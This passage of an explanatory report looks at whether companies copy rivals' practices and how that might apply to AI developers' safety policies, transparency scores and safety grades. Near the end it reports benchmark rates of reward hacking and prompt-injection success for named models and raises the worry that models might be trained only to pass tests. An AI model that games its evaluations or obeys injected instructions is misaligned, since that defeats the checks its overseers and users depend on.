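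In an early draft, Cao, Liang and Zhan (2016) interpreted the fall in competitors' share prices as a sign of a competitive threat. In their account, when a company adopts greener technology, some of its competitors' customers may switch to it, so investors sell the competitors' shares. The competitors then copy the technology to win customers back. They rejected the explanation that investors sold because they expected wasteful copying, since alliance partners also copied and their shares rose.

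The later draft, which contains the figures above, attributed copying among competitors mainly to herding. On this view, companies copied one another to keep up, without checking whether it would be profitable, and investors lowered the share prices of those least able to afford it. The abstract of the published version of *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* returns to competitive threat as the explanation, reporting that shares fell significantly for competitors that would find it harder to catch up.

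Share prices can't settle the question, because investors reacted within days, long before any competitor had changed its practices. They may have expected lost customers, the cost of copying, or both, so in the terms used for governments, competition and emulation are both possible. The effect was 0.17 where the voting company faced strong competition from similar products and an insignificant 0.05 where it did not, which seems to favour competition as the explanation. But emulation could produce the same pattern if companies care more about looking respectable beside close competitors than distant ones.

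*Institutional Investor Horizon and CSR Peer Imitation*, which also uses close votes, found that competitors with many long-term investors imitated the voting company even though their own share prices fell at first. Imitation later raised their value by reducing the risk to their cash flow. This is hard to reconcile with thoughtless herding, at least for these companies. However, long-term investors may have picked companies that were going to improve anyway.

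Some companies openly cite their peers to justify their governance rules. *Peer Group Governance* (2026), a law article, examines how they do this using lists of peers originally drawn up to set executive pay. One company defended keeping its minimum shareholding for investors to call a special meeting. It pointed out that more than 65% of its 23 listed peers either set the minimum at 25% or higher or gave investors no such right at all. An AI developer could similarly defend the absence of a safeguard by pointing out that most of its rivals also lack it.

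### Companies that share directors

In the 1980s, many American companies feared hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Two devices became common in response. A poison pill typically lets every shareholder except the hostile buyer purchase new shares at a steep discount once the buyer's stake passes a set level, which dilutes that stake and makes the takeover much more expensive. A golden parachute promises executives a large payment if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

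Davis (1991), in *Agents Without Principles*, followed Fortune 500 companies from 1984 to 1989, as the poison pill, a takeover defense, spread among them. Companies were more likely to adopt it if they shared directors with earlier adopters. Davis and Greve (1997) found that poison pills spread quickly through shared directors, while golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs after a takeover, spread slowly among companies located near each other.

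Davis and Greve attributed the difference to how legitimate each device seemed to the people who could pass it on. A director who had approved a pill on one board could explain and defend it on another. A parachute pays executives personally, which makes it harder to defend, and companies may have looked to local business norms for reassurance. The two devices spread among the same kind of companies, in the same decade and in response to the same threat, but through different kinds of proximity. Whether location matters more than shared directors may therefore depend on the practice.

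These findings are correlations. A company that wants a poison pill may recruit directors who have already approved one elsewhere, in which case the shared director is a result of the company's preferences. *Peer Effects in Corporate Governance Practices* (Foroughi, Marcus and colleagues, 2022) uses changes in state law to try to rule this out.

Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed universal demand laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to act before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. Each law applies only to companies incorporated in that state, but their directors may also sit on the boards of companies incorporated elsewhere. Foroughi and colleagues studied whether those other companies changed their governance practices too. They counted only directors who held both seats before the law passed, so the law could not have influenced their appointment.

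The outcome was an index from 0 to 6 that counts rules protecting managers from shareholders and takeovers, including poison pills and golden parachutes. For each point by which the laws raised the index at linked companies, the index rose by 0.333 at companies the laws did not cover (Marcus, 2021). Shared directors had more influence if they sat on the governance committee, and less if the rest of the board had experience of takeover attempts. This fits boards learning from shared directors, since inexperienced boards have more to learn. Marcus acknowledges that it also fits a career motive, in which directors become friendlier to managers because they expect this to win them more board seats.

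The estimate is, roughly, a ratio:

$$\text{peer effect} = \frac{\text{change at linked companies outside the law's reach}}{\text{change at companies the law covered}}$$

If a law raised the index by 0.30 at the companies it covered and by 0.10 at the companies linked to them, the ratio would be about 0.33. But if the law didn't change the index at the companies it covered, the denominator would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

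Ahn, Patatoukas and Davidoff Solomon (2025), in *Universal Demand Laws Did Not Increase Management Entrenchment*, argue that earlier researchers mistook some existing company rules for responses to these laws. Those researchers had relied on surveys of company rules taken two or three years apart. If a law took effect between two surveys, any rule adopted in that interval looked like a response to the law, even if the company had adopted it first. In a 2023 draft by Ahn and colleagues, 20 of 110 covered companies appeared to have raised their protections after the law, but when the researchers looked up the dates, they found that 13 had done so before it. With the dates corrected, the estimated effect of the laws was indistinguishable from zero.

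The critique targets Appel (2019), which reported that the laws increased these protections, but Ahn and colleagues list Foroughi's study among those that depend on that finding. If they are right, the laws caused no change for shared directors to carry from one company to another, and the 0.333 is not a peer effect. The linked companies may have changed for reasons of their own. For instance, the 20 companies in the critique had trailed the market by as much as 38% in the two years before they added protections, which suggests they were reacting to poor performance. Until someone repeats the analysis of linked companies with corrected dates, Foroughi's study is weak evidence that governance practices spread through boards.

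*Social Networks and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Alves, 2020) provides better evidence of directors' influence. It covers about 3,000 of the largest listed American companies from 2001 to 2016. It treats two companies as connected if they shared a director, or if their directors or executives had worked or studied together or held active roles in the same clubs and charities.

Alves's main method uses companies that are two steps apart. Suppose company A's directors know company B's directors, and B competes with company C, which has no tie to A. If C improves its practices, B has a competitive reason to follow, as Cao and colleagues found. If A then improves as well, the change most likely spread through B. The method avoids the reflection problem because C is not responding to A.

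Companies with an average level of social responsibility raised it by 16% when the average among the companies they were connected to rose by one standard deviation. The influence came through networks of directors, with no sign of it among executives. It was stronger at companies whose boards had a committee on social responsibility. As in the study of close votes, there was no evidence that companies copied reductions in harm.

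The method assumes that C affects A only through B, which is hard to verify because A's directors could read about C in the newspaper. Alves's result is also partly about location, because the study counted ties through universities, clubs and past jobs only if the two headquarters were in the same metropolitan region. The study controls for changes that affected all companies in a region, but it can't show whether acquaintances in distant cities would have had the same influence.

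Shared board seats may matter less than they did in the 1980s. Chu and Davis (2016) found that board links to several earlier adopters no longer explained how practices spread among American companies. Alves counted a wider range of acquaintances and still found an effect after excluding companies that shared a director, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

Companies can also be linked by shared owners. *Traveling Governance Effect of Shareholder Activism* finds that companies tended to adopt clawbacks, which are rules for recovering pay from executives, after other companies held by the same activist investors had done so. If an investor pressed each company in turn, that would be closer to coercion than to copying, though the adoption dates would look the same either way.

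### Companies in the same area

Evidence on location comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In 2009 it began sending a press release to local media and trade publications whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold much as Cao and colleagues used the 50% vote. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below $40,000 probably had similar safety records, but only those above it received the publicity. Johnson examined what happened afterwards at other nearby workplaces in the same industry.

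A press release led to 73% fewer violations at such workplaces within 5 kilometres, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) puts the reduction at about 36% within 10 kilometres and 30% within 50. The effect therefore weakened sharply over the first few kilometres and only slightly after that. Local news and word of mouth may explain the strong effect close by, while trade publications could reach employers at any distance.

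Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. Johnson told Safety+Health magazine that this figure depends on assumptions. One is that inspectors make about 311 visits to other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles after a release. The American Economic Association compares the 73% reduction with earlier research finding that a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. By that comparison, publicity about a neighbour had a larger effect than an inspector's visit, though only at the closest workplaces.

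Violations come to light only where inspectors go, a problem Johnson addresses in an online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*. If a press release changed which workplaces inspectors visited, recorded violations could fall without any improvement in safety. The study also found fewer injuries at other workplaces, which makes this explanation less likely.

The other employers were probably not copying anyone, because the press releases described a workplace that had broken the rules and contained no good practice to adopt. Johnson calls the effect general deterrence, meaning that employers improve to avoid the same treatment. Companies made changes only where they faced a threat of union action, and Johnson concludes that they wanted to avoid a costly response from their workers. If the publicity had only reminded them that OSHA could fine them too, employers in areas with weak unions should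 have reacted as well.

Fear of the regulator could still have played a part, because organised workers may be more willing to report hazards to OSHA, which would make inspections more likely where unions are strong. Either way, an employer was responding to what had happened to a neighbour, and not necessarily to the neighbour's own safety practices. A public rebuke of one AI developer could similarly lead others to tighten their safeguards, and an observer might mistake this for copying.

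Johnson compared workplaces in the same industry at different distances, while Marquis and Tilcsik (2016) studied how industry and location combine to influence charitable giving by large American companies. They argued that companies pay particular attention to others in both their industry and their home community, and their results supported this. For example, other Chicago banks would influence a Chicago bank more than banks elsewhere or Chicago manufacturers would.

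Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett (2007) studied how two families of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) spread between countries: ISO 9000 for quality management and ISO 14000 for environmental management. Outside auditors certify companies to these standards. The researchers compared geographic proximity, trade and cultural similarity as reasons that certification in one country might encourage certification in another.

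Geographic proximity mattered for both standards. The other main channel was trade for ISO 9000 and cultural similarity for ISO 14000. This difference makes sense if foreign buyers want proof that a supplier's products are reliable but care less about how it manages its waste. As with poison pills and golden parachutes, the kind of closeness that mattered depended on the practice. The study used national totals, so it can't show that any particular company copied another. A certificate also doesn't prove that a factory runs differently.

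### Can these results be applied to AI developers?

The results on competitors seem the most relevant. In their 2016 draft, Cao and colleagues argued that the effect should matter most in industries where a few large companies compete with similar strategies. The leading AI developers fit this description, since they sell similar chatbots and coding tools to many of the same customers. If the analogy holds, they should be at least as likely to copy one another as the average listed company is to copy its competitors.

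But the practices that competitors copied in these studies were often fairly cheap. A recycling programme does not delay a company's main product, whereas a demanding safety test can hold up a model while rivals release theirs. The research on firms therefore offers little evidence on whether companies copy safeguards that reduce their sales. It gives more reason to expect developers to copy published policies, reports and staff programmes than to delay a release because a rival did.

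Rival developers are unlikely to share directors, because American antitrust law generally prohibits one person from sitting on the boards of two competing corporations. Alves's result, which concerns companies in different industries, suggests that a director who also sits on the board of a bank or an aircraft manufacturer might bring that company's audit rules to an AI developer. This would be diffusion but not a peer effect.

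Several leading developers are based in or near San Francisco, so a company's local peers are often also its main competitors. If Marquis and Tilcsik are right, these companies should influence one another strongly, but a researcher could not easily tell whether that influence came from the shared city or the shared market.

The study of close votes cannot feasibly be repeated with AI developers. Many are private companies with no public shareholder votes on such proposals. Alphabet and Meta hold such votes, but their founders own shares with extra voting rights, so a proposal the founders oppose has little chance of coming close to a majority.

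Numbers are another obstacle. Suppose an experiment with twelve developers gave six of them, chosen at random, a push equal to Cao's main estimate, about 0.38 standard deviations. The difference between the averages of the two groups would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{6}} \approx 0.58$$

standard deviations, which is larger than the effect itself. A conventional statistical test would detect the effect only about one time in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 110 developers in each group. With a dozen developers, a finding of no copying would therefore mean very little, and only a much larger effect would be visible.

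Basic facts about AI developers' practices are harder to establish than facts about listed companies. OSHA's inspectors can enter workplaces and count violations, and American companies must disclose their takeover defences in public filings. Despite those filings, researchers who relied on surveys taken two or three years apart misjudged whether 13 of 20 changes came before or after a law. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI developers, whose published policies may appear long after the practices they describe.

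## Does a rival's better performance create pressure to change?

A rival's better results can put pressure on a developer even if the rival has not adopted any new practice. Suppose attackers try the same tricks on two companies' chatbots, and one gives out dangerous instructions far more often than the other. Customers, journalists and regulators then have reason to think that the company with the less safe chatbot could have done better. This is yardstick competition, in which observers judge an organisation by comparing its results with those of similar ones, and the organisation acts with that comparison in mind.

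Andrei Shleifer gave the idea its standard form in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). A regulator often can't tell whether a local monopoly has high costs because it is wasteful or because it operates under difficult conditions. If the regulator covers each firm's costs, no firm has a reason to cut them. Shleifer proposed paying each firm according to the average costs of similar firms. A hospital paid this way keeps whatever it saves and loses money if it is wasteful, even if it never competes with the other hospitals for patients.

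### What a comparison can reveal

A small model shows when comparison helps. Each organisation's result has three parts:

$$\text{result} = \text{effort} + \text{common shock} + \text{own luck}$$

For an AI developer, the result could be a score for how well its model resists a standard set of attacks. A new attack technique that works on every developer's models is a common shock. Luck is anything that happens to affect only one model.

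Let the common shock have a variance of 4 and luck a variance of 1. An observer who sees only developer A's result can't remove either, so the result varies around A's effort with a variance of 5. Subtracting developer B's result cancels the common shock:

$$\text{A's result} - \text{B's result} = \text{difference in effort} + \text{difference in luck}$$

The only remaining noise is the two pieces of luck, which have a combined variance of 2. If both kinds of noise are normally distributed, a developer making the usual effort will score at least two points below expectations about 19% of the time, so one bad result is weak evidence of low effort. If A and B make equal effort, B will outscore A by at least two points only about 8% of the time. Comparing A with the average of four rivals would reduce the variance further, to 1.25.

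All this depends on the developers facing the same shock. If their shocks have the same variance but a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the difference is $10 - 8\rho$. This is lower than 5, the variance without a comparison, only when $\rho$ is above 0.625. If the shocks are unrelated, it is 10, so a simple comparison has twice the variance of no comparison. Neighbours often face the same shocks, such as a regional recession, but not always. A developer of coding tools in San Francisco may have more in common with a competitor in London than with the image-generation company next door.

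Comparison also measures only relative effort, so if A and B are both careless, the difference between their results won't show it.

### Governors and their neighbours' taxes

*Incumbent Behavior* (Besley and Case, 1992) applies the idea to American governors. Voters can't easily tell whether a tax rise pays for unavoidable costs or for waste, but they can compare it with taxes in a neighbouring state, which probably faces similar costs. In the simplest version of the model, two states have identical costs, and some governors are honest while others overcharge by a fixed amount. Voters who look only at their own state sometimes re-elect an overcharging governor because the tax seems plausible, but those who compare states do so only if the neighbouring governor overcharges too. If half of all governors are honest, comparison halves the chance of re-electing an overcharging one.

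Governors can anticipate this and adjust their taxes. When costs are low, a bad governor can overcharge fully and still look acceptable. When costs are somewhat higher, the governor holds back to keep the job. When costs are very high, holding back enough to win isn't worth it, so the governor overcharges fully and accepts defeat. A lower tax in a neighboring state makes voters less tolerant, so some governors hold back while others give up on re-election and overcharge fully. Yardstick competition can therefore make some results worse, at least until the next election.

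The study covered the 48 contiguous states and defined neighbours as states that share a border. Besley and Case chose this definition because such states tend to face similar shocks and their voters hear about each other through the same media. How much people hear about rival AI developers depends little on distance, because the same journalists and customers follow companies in different countries.

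They measured tax changes over two years, using the income tax owed by a couple with an income of $40,000 in one dataset and the income and sales taxes collected per resident in another. The first dataset covered 85 elections and the second up to 266. They also counted as defeated any governor who could have run again but sought no office.

Converted to probabilities, their estimates from the first dataset imply that a governor with a 40% chance of losing office would face about a 64% chance after raising the couple's tax by $100. If the neighbouring states also raised theirs by $100, the chance would be only about 46%. The second dataset gave similar estimates. Besley and Case described the effect of neighbours' taxes in that dataset as significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

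Governors also seemed to follow their neighbours when setting taxes. Since a shared recession could raise taxes in neighbouring states at the same time, Besley and Case predicted neighbours' tax changes from conditions in those states, such as unemployment and the age of the population, and used only the predicted part. They estimated that a one-dollar rise in neighbouring states' taxes led to a rise in a state's own taxes of 65 cents in the first dataset (standard error 36 cents) and 27 cents in the second (standard error 22 cents). When they estimated taxes and elections together, the estimates fell to 15 and 7 cents.

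The method gives a causal estimate only if conditions in a neighbouring state affect a state's taxes solely through the neighbour's taxes. That is doubtful, because unemployment across the border can also hurt businesses at home. Besley and Case also raise the possibility, suggested by the economist Richard Zeckhauser, that voters have their own idea of a reasonable tax rise and neighbours' taxes just happen to track it.

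Researchers can use term limits to separate yardstick competition from other explanations. A governor who can't run again has no election to lose, so neighbours' taxes should matter less, whereas competition for residents and businesses should affect every governor. Besley and Case (1995) used a test of this kind in the published version of their study, as have later researchers. The equivalent test for AI would compare developers that depend on outsiders' approval, such as those selling to cautious corporate customers, with developers that don't.

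### When managers do the comparing

Managers can also compare themselves with rivals when nobody outside is watching. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that companies don't constantly look for the best possible way of working. They look for changes when results fall below an aspiration level, the result their managers regard as good enough. A simple version is:

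$$\text{aspiration level} = w \times \text{own past result} + (1-w) \times \text{rivals' average result}$$

The weight $w$ is how much managers care about their developer's past performance relative to that of its rivals. Suppose a developer's model resists 80% of attacks, up from 75% a year earlier, while rivals' models resist 90% on average. With equal weights, the aspiration level is 82.5%, so the managers look for improvements. If they consider only the developer's past performance, the level is 75% and they are satisfied.

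Henrich Greve tested the theory on American radio stations in *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998). Stations were more likely to switch format, such as from one style of music to another, when their audience fell below its own past level or that of comparable stations. This evidence is correlational, and audience size is a purely commercial measure. It supports the idea that falling behind prompts change, but a new format isn't necessarily an improvement.

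The theory also doesn't specify which result managers care about. A developer that is last on safety but first in sales may feel no need to change. If it trails its rivals in model capability instead, the same process could make it hurry.

### Ratings and peer review in dangerous industries

Research on pollution and nuclear power is closer to safety. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel's *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010) studied companies that KLD, the rating company whose scores Cao and colleagues used, began to rate when it widened its coverage. Investors relied on KLD's ratings to pick or avoid companies. Companies that received poor environmental ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The response was concentrated among companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain.

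KLD widened its coverage for its own reasons, so this is fairly good causal evidence that ratings can change conduct. It is weaker evidence about the effect of poor ratings in particular, because KLD gave those to companies with worse records, which also had more emissions to cut.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities went further and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other utilities to inspect each plant. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), INPO kept its ratings from the public but revealed them to the utilities' chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where the heads of the worst-rated plants had to sit among their peers while everyone learned their ratings.

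The utilities had an unusually strong reason to care about each other's results, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Safety indicators such as the number of emergency shutdowns improved greatly during the 1980s, and Rees gave INPO much of the credit. But the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the same accident, so INPO's effect is hard to separate from the effects of the accident and the new rules.

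Peer pressure also had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The utility's leadership changed only after the regulator ordered the plant to shut in 1987 and INPO then took its complaints to the utility's board.

The chemical industry tried something similar with less success. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, the industry's American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that committed members to a code of safety and environmental practices. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They found that members did not improve faster, and found some evidence that members improved more slowly.

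Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so the comparison can't establish exactly what the programme did, but its results are hard to reconcile with a large benefit. Members could fall short without any explicit penalty, whereas a badly rated nuclear plant faced embarrassment in front of its peers and a regulator that could close it. Comparing performance probably changes conduct mainly when someone will act on the results. Public scorecards of AI developers fall between these two cases, because they embarrass poor performers publicly but carry no penalty.

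### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models, including the training data, the computing power used and the effects on society. A high score means a developer is open about its models but doesn't necessarily mean they are safe.

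| Edition | Developers | Average | Highest score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The developers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 or 41 | 95 | 7 developers, and the index team for the other 6 |

The first edition assessed 100 aspects of transparency, and the top scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The second edition used the same 100 indicators, so comparing the two is the best test of whether low scorers catch up. They did at first. Among the eight developers in both editions, the four with the lowest scores in 2023 gained about 25 points on average, and the other four gained about 13. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 and Amazon from 12 to 41, while OpenAI moved only from 48 to 49.

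Rivals' scores may have had little to do with the improvement. In 2023 the team searched for public information itself, but in 2024 it asked developers to file reports, and much of the improvement came from facts they disclosed for the first time in the process. This request may have influenced developers more than trailing their rivals did. Low scorers also had more left to disclose, and some had probably scored low partly because the team missed information that was already public. The second edition included only developers that agreed to file a report, which would raise the average even if no developer had changed.

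The average score fell sharply in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025). The new average was 40 according to Stanford University (2025), or 41 according to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. For this edition, the team changed the indicators for the first time, adding some and making several others stricter. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time.

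The newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, explain only part of the fall in the average transparency score from 58 to 40. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that they scored 14 each. Leaving them out raises the average only to about 45. The effect of the stricter indicators is harder to measure, because that would require scoring the 2024 reports by the 2025 rules.

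In the worked model's terms, a stricter rule is a shock common to every developer. It can explain why the average fell, but not why IBM rose from 64 to 95 under the same rules. IBM had shown that a very high score was possible, yet the other twelve companies averaged only about 36.

This may be because the leading AI developers don't regard IBM as a rival. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the same industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and all finished in the middle of the ranking. If each compares itself with the other four, none has much reason to feel behind. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives a simpler explanation, that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. The range of scores, from 14 to 95, fits both explanations.

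### Safety grades from 2024 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, began publishing its AI Safety Index in December 2024. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose was not to shame anybody, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* (2024). Outside experts grade developers from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They use absolute standards, so every developer can get a low grade.

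The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025, 2026) gives numerical scores for its second and fourth editions, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ | C or C+ (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
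| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The July 2026 report lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as both a C and a C+, so the apparent drop since December 2025 may only reflect how the Institute rounded the score.

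As a group, the lower-graded developers barely caught up with Anthropic over the year to July 2026. Anthropic's lead over the average of the other six developers graded in both summers went from 1.45 points in 2025 to 1.39 in 2026. Without xAI, the lead shrank more, from 1.46 to 1.27, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai each gained between 0.18 and 0.26 points. Each of those gains is less than one step on the grading scale, such as from a C to a C+.

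Some of these changes are small enough to be noise. The overall score is the average of six area scores, each of which is the average of several experts' grades. If four experts grade an area and one of them raises a grade from C to B, the overall score rises by 0.04, which is twice Anthropic's gain over the year. The panel's membership has also changed slightly, and experts can weigh the evidence within each area as they like. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute added indicators on military use and on responses to major safety incidents, and kept the other 35 from the previous edition.

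Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in half a year. This seems to be the best case for pressure from better-rated rivals, but the grades can't show whether Meta wanted to look better beside OpenAI or Google or changed for other reasons. The experts noted that Meta's attitude to advanced AI's risks had changed after a leadership reshuffle. Legal deadlines were also approaching in the United States and Europe, and as they neared, five developers, including Meta, published or updated fuller safety frameworks.

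The fall in xAI's score is equally ambiguous. The company answered the Institute's survey for earlier editions but not for the 2026 one, and the index counts participation as one of its indicators. The experts also criticised the company over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of real people, including minors. A company might behave this way because it had given up on catching its rivals, like a governor who expects to lose anyway, or because it had never cared about the comparison.

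Anthropic's score hardly moved, as the theory of aspiration levels would predict for a company already ahead of its rivals. A C+ was enough for first place in three successive editions. The overall grade can also hide important changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index's reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

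### Which companies responded?

Taking part in the Institute's survey suggests that a company takes the comparison seriously. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey. The other four developers did not, and they had the four lowest scores. Poor scores may discourage companies from answering, but the effect could also run the other way, because refusing to answer lowers a score directly and leaves the experts with less evidence. Either way, the index seems to have the least influence on the companies with the lowest scores.

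Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the seven companies that submitted their own reports for the 2025 transparency index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index team wrote the reports for Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, and all of these except Anthropic later ignored the safety survey. Anthropic and Mistral had submitted their own reports in 2024, so the index lost some of the cooperation that had helped raise scores that year.

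Neither index tests whether a low grade changes what companies do. A researcher could try to copy Chatterji and Toffel's design by comparing developers just before and after an index first covers them. But developers enter an index because they are important, and companies that have just become important get new attention from customers and governments whether or not they are graded.

A newer scorecard, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, is closer to the comparison in the worked model because it measures how developers' models behave instead of what the companies publish. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs the tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. Its rate was 0.8%, against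 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google did much better on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against its Gemini 4 Argon, the best result of any model, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The two Google results come from different models, but the contrast shows how a company can choose the comparison that suits it. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". If scores rise in later editions, researchers will have to check whether the models have become safer or developers have just trained them to pass these tests.

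## In what order did AI developers adopt frontier safety policies, and why?

Frontier safety policies provide the longest record of a safety practice spreading among AI developers. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies had published their own by March 2025. Companies weren't randomly exposed to Anthropic's influence, so this record can't be used to estimate the causal effect of that influence. But the adoptions came at very uneven intervals, which helps in choosing between explanations.

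The policies consist mostly of if-then rules. A developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice enough help to build a biological weapon, and promises to test for them. If a model has one of these abilities, the developer must add safeguards before releasing it, and in some cases before training it further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* separates the threshold that triggers extra safeguards from the standard those safeguards have to meet. A policy can define the threshold precisely and leave the standard vague, or the reverse.

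### The order of adoption

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. The order below follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the companies that have published one.

| Date | Policies published | Commitments and laws |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
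| Mid-2024 | Magic, Naver | |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft) | Deadline for the Seoul commitments |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia | |
| July 2025 | | The EU publishes its code of practice |
| August 2025 | xAI (final version) | Duties under the EU's AI Act begin to apply |
| By November 2025 | Z.ai (disputed) | |
| January 2026 | | California's SB 53 takes effect |

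Some of these companies are not obvious rivals of Anthropic. Magic is a coding start-up, Naver is a South Korean internet company, G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Cohere is a Canadian company that sells models to businesses.

The Seoul commitments came out of a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in May 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would regard a risk as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The signatories had until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to publish the details. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of the sixteen already had detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had released its policy just before the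 Seoul summit.

Four more companies later signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), with new names added on 7 February 2025, only days before the deadline. By March, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy that METR recognised. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing rules or Samsung's framework for AI on its own devices. The other six had published nothing comparable: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

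Researchers disagree about which developer adopted a policy last. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) as having published a framework by November 2025, but METR left the company off its list of published policies a month later. Nvidia is therefore the latest undisputed adopter.

When a company seems to have adopted a safety policy also depends on which document counts. Before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government compiled a list of companies' published safety policies, including one from Meta. So Meta had a safety policy of some kind within weeks of Anthropic's, but didn't publish one with thresholds for dangerous abilities until February 2025.

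### What the later policies have in common

The twelve policies are quite similar by a simple checklist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025, updated that December) checked them for nine elements. All twelve described safeguards for releasing a model, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specified how often the developer would test, and nine gave conditions for halting a release. Eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the developer to testing that would draw out a model's full abilities.

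The checklist sets a low bar. For accountability, METR counted intentions to set up oversight, whether or not anyone had set it up.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the same twelve policies for thoroughness. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, and drew their 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for a decent treatment with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks).

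The table adds up METR's elements for each developer and sets the total beside the score.

| Developer, in order of adoption | Elements in METR's checklist (out of 9) | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
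| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |

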